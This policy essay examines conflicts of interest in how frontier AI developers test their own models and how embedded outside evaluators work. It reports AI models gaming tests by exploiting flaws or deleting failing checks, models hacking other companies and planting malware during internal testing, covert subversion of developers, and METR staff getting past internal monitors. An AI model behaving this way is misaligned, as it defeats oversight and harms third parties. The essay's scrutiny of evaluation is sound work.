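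The law offers this view some support. In *Withrow v Larkin*, the US Supreme Court let one body both investigate and decide, and a developer could argue necessity because only it can test an unreleased model. But the court was much stricter in cases where mayors acted as judges and convictions brought in money. The necessity argument is also weak because outsiders lack access only when the developer withholds it. The evaluator METR worked inside a developer in March 2026, which suggests that companies can grant access when they want to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes that work as the first of its kind. At most, necessity justifies letting a developer run the tests, but not letting it be the only one to judge them.

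### From a test result to a published claim

At OpenAI, staff test the model and write one report on its abilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group then reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes this group as internal leaders from across the company, and lets OpenAI's leadership approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions and, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its safety commitments, can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The company publishes its findings when it launches the model.

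The people who run the tests do not decide whether to launch, and a board committee can stop a launch. But the advisory group can only make recommendations, and the committee relies heavily on information from lower levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside critic, criticizes the framework for including almost nothing on the evaluations. A weak test could therefore pass through every later stage without anyone breaking a rule.

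Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, has somewhat more distance from management. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewers. It also promised the trustees regular briefings. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research centre's analysis of an earlier version of the policy, identifies a limited veto as well. If Anthropic justifies a launch partly on the grounds that the model adds little to existing risk, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. An independent party must review the report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report, but GovAI considers "highly capable" a very high bar.

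Outsiders see only the published results of a developer's testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards vary widely in how they describe third-party involvement and often leave out the methods. Companies also frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new risk assessment, so a published claim may describe a model that customers no longer use.

In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the public had to trust what AI companies said about their own tests, because nobody required the companies to run the tests or report them in a standard way. The law has begun to address this. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit a California transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company's own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

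### Applying the three steps to a launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model next month, and its own staff are testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has an interest in the outcome, because a bad result could mean a delay, expensive new safeguards or no launch at all, while competitors carry on selling. Competition can be an explicit factor in the launch decision. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI changed its policy so that it might release a model posing a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A major launch can affect a developer's whole business, and its employees often own part of it, whereas the case in *Ebner* could barely change the value of the judges' shares.

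That interest could affect the result through something as ordinary as deciding which results to check again. If a model is so close to a danger threshold that each run of the test has an even chance of crossing it, a team that always reports its first run will report a crossing half the time. A team that accepts a reassuring first run, but repeats an alarming one and reports the second result, will report a crossing only a quarter of the time, even though every number it publishes is true.

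The second team may have had a good reason for each repeat, because alarming results often contain errors. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks about 13 hours long. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding them cut the estimate to about 6 hours. The correction was sensible, but it shows how much an estimate can depend on which results are thrown out. A developer makes many such judgements in the weeks before a launch. It also decides when to stop trying to draw out a dangerous ability, and the British hacking exercises show that stopping early can produce a much lower score.

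It is harder to say whether the fear is reasonable. A fair-minded observer would know about the advisory group, the board committee and Anthropic's decision to raise its own risk rating. The observer might also expect less neutrality from a company than from a judge, as the High Court expected less of the minister in *Jia*. But Hughes's careful work did not save the council's decision in *Isbester*. Gageler's version of the test covers the whole process, and here the same company trains the model, tests it, approves the launch and writes the public account. Moving the decision between departments limits what any single employee can do, but everyone involved still works for the company that wants to sell the model.

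The fear that a conflict of interest will bias the result seems reasonable where the result depends on judgement, such as whether a test was inconclusive or how to rate the overall risk. There is much less reason for it when outsiders can reproduce a score. But developers have the best reason to keep tests secret when they measure the most dangerous abilities, which makes those scores harder for outsiders to reproduce.

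### FrontierMath

Much of the public evidence about developers' influence on testing concerns benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Developers want high scores on maths benchmarks and low scores on tests of weapons knowledge, but they can influence both in much the same ways.

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems. OpenAI's o3 model set a record on it the following month, around the time Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and answers, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but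 it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it, though Epoch could have told them that an AI company was paying. In a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract barred the group from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

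OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development, and nothing in Epoch's account contradicts that denial. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the reported score was accurate. But The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the problems whose answers OpenAI did not have. As with apprehended bias, OpenAI's score needed an independent check whether or not anyone accused the company of cheating.

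A set of 50 problems allows only a rough check. If a model could solve 25 percent of such problems, chance would usually put its score on 50 of them between 13 and 37 percent. That range is too wide to reveal a modest advantage from having seen the other answers. The funding is at least no longer hidden. Our World in Data's description of the FrontierMath data mentions both the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

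### Choosing the best of 27 tries

A developer can also gain an advantage when somebody else does the measuring. On the public website Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model before making one public. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

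Every measured score reflects both skill and luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one. Suppose a company submits N equally good versions of a model, with measured scores s₁ to s_N. If N is at least 2 and the scores can differ, then E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁], so the highest score is on average higher than a single version's score.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models from other companies or labs ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

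Arena disputed how much this matters. It replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is true, but a company could still benefit from such chance differences. Arena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

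The experiment's margins of error were about 21 points either way, which would normally mean that luck moves a score by around 11 points. By this rough estimate, the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high. That is far less than 100, but in the experiment, 17 points could move a model several places in the ranking.

Both sides had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site and, they complained, got less exposure there than its larger rivals. Arena was defending its own product. It said any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and it promised to mark some scores "provisional" until they had 2,000 fresh votes after release.

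The same thing could happen in a safety test where a lower score is better. If a developer measured ten versions of a model for dangerous knowledge and launched the one with the lowest score, that score would probably understate the model's danger. Testing the chosen version again would remove the effect of luck, as fresh votes do on Arena. But outsiders can only ask for a second test if they know how many versions the developer tested the first time.

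### Evaluators who also sell to developers

Some companies that rank AI models also sell products or services to the models' developers. Scale AI sells training data to OpenAI and Cohere and publishes a leaderboard that includes their models. It keeps its test questions private, which stops developers from training on them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a post on a machine-learning conference's blog, argues that this arrangement also gives such a company a reason to design tests that suit its clients.

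The post includes an experiment in which nobody has a bad motive. The AI models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the staff of two data companies. Each answered 10,000 questions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two new models' replies to 805 further questions. GPT-4o was almost evenly split, preferring the model trained on its own answers 407 times to 396. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 489 times to 314.

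The experiment shows how a seller of training data could favour its customers without intending to. The company teaches a model its own preferences in answers, then judges the model by them. This was one small experiment with AI models in place of human experts, so it can't show how large the effect is at Scale AI. The post recommends that evaluators declare their financial relationships, but that would not remove this kind of bias, because the bias does not come from money.

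Arena now sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) reports that by June the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among Arena's customers. This is not evidence that Arena ranks its customers too highly, and because the public casts the votes, its staff have limited influence over the results. But Arena does decide how often each model appears and when to retire it, and Singh and colleagues criticised its practices in both areas.

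### What developers leave out

Published reports suggest that outside evaluations are more informative than developers' self-testing, at least for social harms, contrary to what developers might argue. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued alongside new models with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. It scored each for detail, from 0 to 3, on seven subjects including bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

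The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so a paper without one would rarely turn up, but they included developers' release reports whether or not those contained one. They measured how much detail a report gave, not how good its tests were, and they left out subjects such as biological weapons, which the big developers pay much more attention to.

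The change over time is harder to explain away. Meta reported in detail on bias in its early Llama models but only vaguely in its latest release. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown they could do it. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One, at a company, said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that firms stay silent to avoid looking bad. Another said that such evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Ten anonymous interviews are a small sample, but these two accounts are unusually direct testimony about how a commercial interest shapes what a company publishes.

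The study also supports part of the developers' case, which is that they know things outsiders cannot. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they cannot find out how much electricity its training used or what the company paid the people who labelled its data. However, developers have mostly not disclosed this information. Only about 8 percent of their reports covered the workers who labelled the data.

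### Who owns the testing tools

Developers also build, buy and give away the software that other people use to test AI. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose tools attack AI applications to find weaknesses. More than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies used its tools. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents at work, so Frontier's customers would be checking OpenAI's agents with tests that OpenAI owns.

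Promptfoo also works with models from Anthropic, Google and other rivals, according to the investment research site Sacra. OpenAI would therefore own a tool that businesses use to compare its products with its competitors'. Promptfoo has promised to maintain the free version, whose licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so a quiet change to that version in OpenAI's favour would be easy to spot. But OpenAI gains control of the paid product and of what the team works on next.

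In May 2026, by contrast, Anthropic handed development of its testing tool Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see the tool's results as neutral. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement who funds or governs Meridian Labs. Petri, launched in October 2025, uses one AI model to put another through invented situations and a third to score the tested model's behavior. Anthropic has used it on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute also uses it.

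Because of the transfer, Anthropic no longer controls how Petri develops. But when the company tests a new Claude model, it still chooses the situations and the scoring model and decides what to publish. An outside group that runs Petri on the same model can make those choices differently, which is probably the main benefit of a free and independent tool.

Control of research money has moved towards the developers. The AI Safety Fund uses money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists to pay for work that includes independent evaluation of advanced models. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute (a different body from Meridian Labs), used to manage the fund. When the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over management of the remaining money.

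## The view that outside evaluators should work inside the company

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety practices. Many of them agree with developers that the most useful evidence about a model is inside the company building it, and they want their own staff to examine it there. An evaluator whose staff work inside the company, with access close to that of employees, is called an embedded evaluator. Supporters of the idea include METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models might secretly work against the people who made them.

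### Risks that arise before launch

Testing a finished model comes too late for some risks. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes a January 2025 argument that testing models just before launch does not adequately manage the risk, because they can be dangerous before the public gets them. A developer's staff can use a new model as an agent, with access to the company's code and computers, before anyone else has it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during internal testing.

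Other risks begin in training. Apollo is now checking four claims about OpenAI's models, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes in full. They concern subversion, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
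4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An outside evaluator with only the finished model could test it for subversion, but would struggle with the rest of the investigation. Suppose a coding model earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of checks, and it learns to delete the checks it can't pass. The finished model might not do this when it recognises a test. But the training records would contain many examples, and would also show that the developer had rewarded the habit by mistake.

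Outsiders can't attack a company's internal monitors from a distance. In March 2026, METR published the results of a test in which one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then did the same at OpenAI and also found several. According to a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has said that it fixed the ones affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this. These tests are probably the best evidence for having outside evaluators work inside the company, because the testers found faults that the companies' own staff had missed.

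Embedding also creates new security risks for the company, because every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Access alone does not make an evaluation good. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators also need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Someone who wants to repeat a test may also need the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which most leading developers keep secret.

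### The Forum's five conditions

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, signed by more than 100 people, on the terms under which evaluators should go into a company. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Others run or work for evaluation organisations, which stand to gain from more of this work, although the letter's conditions would also disqualify some evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five:

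1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, control what they publish, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI developers should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them. Evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings.
2. A company should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and should encourage them to reveal where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
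3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should let them speak directly to the board and publish both findings and evidence. A company may remove material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions or reasonable methods. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and a source of money that will survive a bad report.
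5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including candid private conversations with staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The letter concentrates on what the company can do to the evaluator. Evaluators can largely meet the conflict-of-interest rules on their own by turning down money and disclosing ties, but they cannot protect themselves from retaliation, because the company controls the building and the computers and decides whether to invite them back.

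The Forum's letter says that such conditions should become standard and enforceable. It gives a set of terms called AEF-1 as an example of how to write them down, and links to early uses by METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce. It also says that embedding should add to wider public transparency, not replace it.

### Promises and contracts

The letter followed public promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess finished models and the training process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz.

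Developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the Accord commits them to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could therefore meet this commitment while giving evaluators much narrower access than Amodei and Altman had offered.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October and compared it to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

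| Term | Anthropic and METR (October 2026) | OpenAI and its four assessors (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and safety practices | Agreed questions, mainly about alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Access | Six METR staff use internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the evaluation |
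| Payment | METR takes no money but uses free tokens | METR takes no money but uses free tokens |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
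| Ending | A voluntary commitment that Anthropic can withdraw | A voluntary first phase, in which Apollo's team stays for four months |

Anthropic also says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This is stricter than the rule in *Ebner*, where the judges' small shareholdings did not disqualify them. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

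OpenAI's agreements vary a great deal. Under one of them, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR's staff can set their own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model, records of what it did in training, and alerts from the monitors, but they cannot choose to examine a different run.

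Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will report mostly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain a separate company. Even so, a firm that helps debug a model would be hard to describe as an independent judge of that model.

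Apollo accepted an unusual limit on what it can publish. It can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumour and misunderstanding, but a researcher's candid warning may stay private when the records are ambiguous. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

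Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some praise for acting voluntarily. But Altman had promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, and in its announcement OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The announcement mentions the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements may well satisfy the Accord, but that OpenAI appears to be retreating from the stronger promise.

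Mowshowitz seems right about the wording. An employee investigating a risk can follow an odd result into another team's records, whereas an assessor with an agreed scope has to ask for access. OpenAI could reply that giving assessors a narrow question and the right documents produces a better answer than having them work in its offices, and that this is only a first phase. That reply has some merit for Apollo's four claims, each of which calls for particular kinds of evidence. It has less merit for problems nobody has thought of yet, and finding those is one of the main reasons to have evaluators inside the company.

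### What METR found at Anthropic

The fullest test of the idea so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can assess the risks.

METR worked from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before Anthropic announced the wider arrangement. Its team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and staff use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic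 could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, so the comparison could include models the company never released. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

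Inside data on unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

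METR's figure is still uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. With other developers' models included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

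Most of the team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks with gradable answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that nobody knows how well it carries over to messier work.

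METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. If the pace has doubled, a simple reading is that AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

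Anthropic employees' own impressions were much more dramatic. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour rather than a day may still have to wait a week for the training run, and may learn nothing from the experiment.

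### The redactions

Readers cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic used its redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's public report, to remove a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is one of the report's most alarming conclusions, and readers cannot see the details behind it.

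METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended heavily on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

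Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but also defended them on commercial grounds. The safety argument is good if rapid AI progress is dangerous, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would help others do the same. But deleting the same sentences serves both the safety interest and the commercial one, so an outsider can't tell which was the reason for a particular redaction. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

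Besides the redactions, another limit was that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Nothing suggests that the answer would have embarrassed Anthropic, but the possibility gave the company a conflict of interest when it decided to drop the check.

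METR's access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. Brinsa reports that in its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2. It said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

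The public sentence was accurate, and Anthropic had some reason to stay on the lower side because it believed its estimate was too high. But a reader would not have guessed from that sentence that the company's own best estimate was so close to 2. METR says in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it read a private version of the report. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had a much weaker basis for saying so.

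### Friends, funders and a staff of 35

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No". The post appeared in September, soon after Amodei's pledge.

Gyges's main complaint is about social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would therefore be assessing their friends or their boss's friends, and compares this with accountancy, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

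METR's size is another problem. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, against Anthropic's thousands. The later assessment supports this point to some extent. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. That was enough to answer one question about the pace of research, but a team that small could not follow everything a company of thousands does.

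Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses money from AI companies but uses large numbers of free tokens, the product those companies sell. Gyges thinks the tokens are worth millions of dollars but accepts that METR would never resell them. They may still matter, because if a company stopped supplying them, an organisation that relies on them would have to buy tokens or do less research.

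Gyges worries about a longer funding chain. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of nonprofit AI work, and Gyges says its main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the research centre that METR split from in 2023. Gyges says METR has mostly cut that tie but recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

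METR can answer the financial objections better than the social ones. It says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of leading developers. Its supporters include charitable foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Its survival is therefore unlikely to depend on any single $10 million grant. However, its ban doesn't cover donors who own shares in a developer but don't work there, which is the route Gyges describes.

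METR's published work is its best defence against the suspicion that it wants to please Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, crude questions and framing, and said the results were of little use as evidence about the overall level of risk. It could easily have called the survey a useful first step instead.

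The November assessment is weaker evidence of independence. Mowshowitz writes that its main finding surprised METR, and that one of METR's researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But the finding also suited what Anthropic was already saying. Amodei had warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. It also isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred, since rapid progress can both alarm regulators and impress customers.

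The social objection is harder to answer. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. In the November report it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. That was a reasonable response to a known problem, but friendships are harder to list than job offers, and most people with the necessary expertise have friends at the leading companies. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which METR could do without giving up any of its expertise.

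### When the company can withdraw access

The objection Gyges ranks last may matter most. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, so METR's staff will know that the company can remove them if they are too troublesome. The High Court of Australia's three steps for apprehended bias help distinguish this worry from the vaguer ones about friends and funders.

Dependence on access is what might bias METR's decisions, because it can't do this kind of work without a developer's consent. METR has disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

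That dependence can bias a report fairly directly, even if METR writes nothing false. When Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could have refused to continue, complained loudly, or finished the rest of the work and mentioned the change in its report. It chose the last option, which may well have been the most useful, but an evaluator afraid of losing its place would probably have done the same. In the terms Justice Gageler used in *Isbester*, dependence might make an evaluator less willing to press for awkward evidence, and the missing evidence might then change what the report concludes.

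By comparison, the connection through METR's funders is weak. It requires METR's staff to expect that a harsh report would lower the value of Anthropic's shares, that wealthy investors would resent this, and that a grant-maker one or two steps removed from them would then punish METR. Each of these could happen, but Gyges offers no evidence that any of them has.

The grounds for the fear are not very strong in the case of the headline estimate. METR did not build Anthropic's models or approve their release, so it does not combine incompatible roles as Hughes did when she prosecuted Isbester and then sat on the council's panel. A fair-minded observer would also know about METR's critical reviews, its other sources of money and its disclosures. The grounds are stronger for the choice of questions and for how hard METR pushes when Anthropic says no, because readers see only the criticisms that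 METR decided to publish and can't know whether it softened or dropped others.

Redaction is a separate problem because it lets the company shape the published report without influencing the evaluator. Even if METR's staff were impartial, Anthropic would still decide which of their evidence fell within the protected categories. The American report that Gageler quoted in *Isbester* warned about investigators who rely on untested facts they have discovered privately. METR is in much the same position whenever its conclusions rest on evidence its readers cannot see.

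Both companies could reduce these fears by agreeing to stricter terms. If evaluators had access for a fixed period that the company could not cut short, they could publish a harsh interim finding without risking the rest of their work, though they might still worry about the next contract. Someone other than the company could decide disputes over redactions. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

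## The view that the company should neither choose nor pay its evaluator

Critics hold that an evaluator is not independent if the company chooses it, pays it, or must consent to its access. They can object on these grounds to METR working inside Anthropic with Anthropic's permission, without doubting METR's honesty. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Findlay*, where it found a court martial unacceptable because of an officer's powers over it, regardless of what the panel members privately thought.

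Incidents in the summer of 2026 strengthened the argument. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access some months before, and that its models had then hacked three other companies. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody detected this when it happened. The public learned of it because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

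People who accept this premise disagree about what should replace the company's choice and money. They have proposed five main designs.

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government sets or approves it, and verifiers propose methods | The developer can switch, and the government can revoke a licence |
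| Accredited auditors | The developer, under rules against shopping around | Usually the developer | An oversight body, with government approval | The oversight body can withdraw accreditation |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund, with outside advice | The fund |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer picks an insurer, which picks the evaluator | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, while the law fixes the minimum cover | The insurer can replace the evaluator, and the developer can change insurer |
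| Public supervisor | The government | Taxpayers or an industry levy | The government | The government |

Only the pooled fund and the public supervisor give the developer no say in who evaluates it. The other designs leave it some choice and try to deter leniency by penalizing evaluators for it.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has developed an approach called regulatory markets. A government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to pursue them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. Hadfield and Jack Clark make the case for this approach in *Regulatory Markets*. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would oversee.

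Supporters want private regulators because officials understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and because detailed rules soon go out of date. Competing regulators would have a reason to keep improving their methods.

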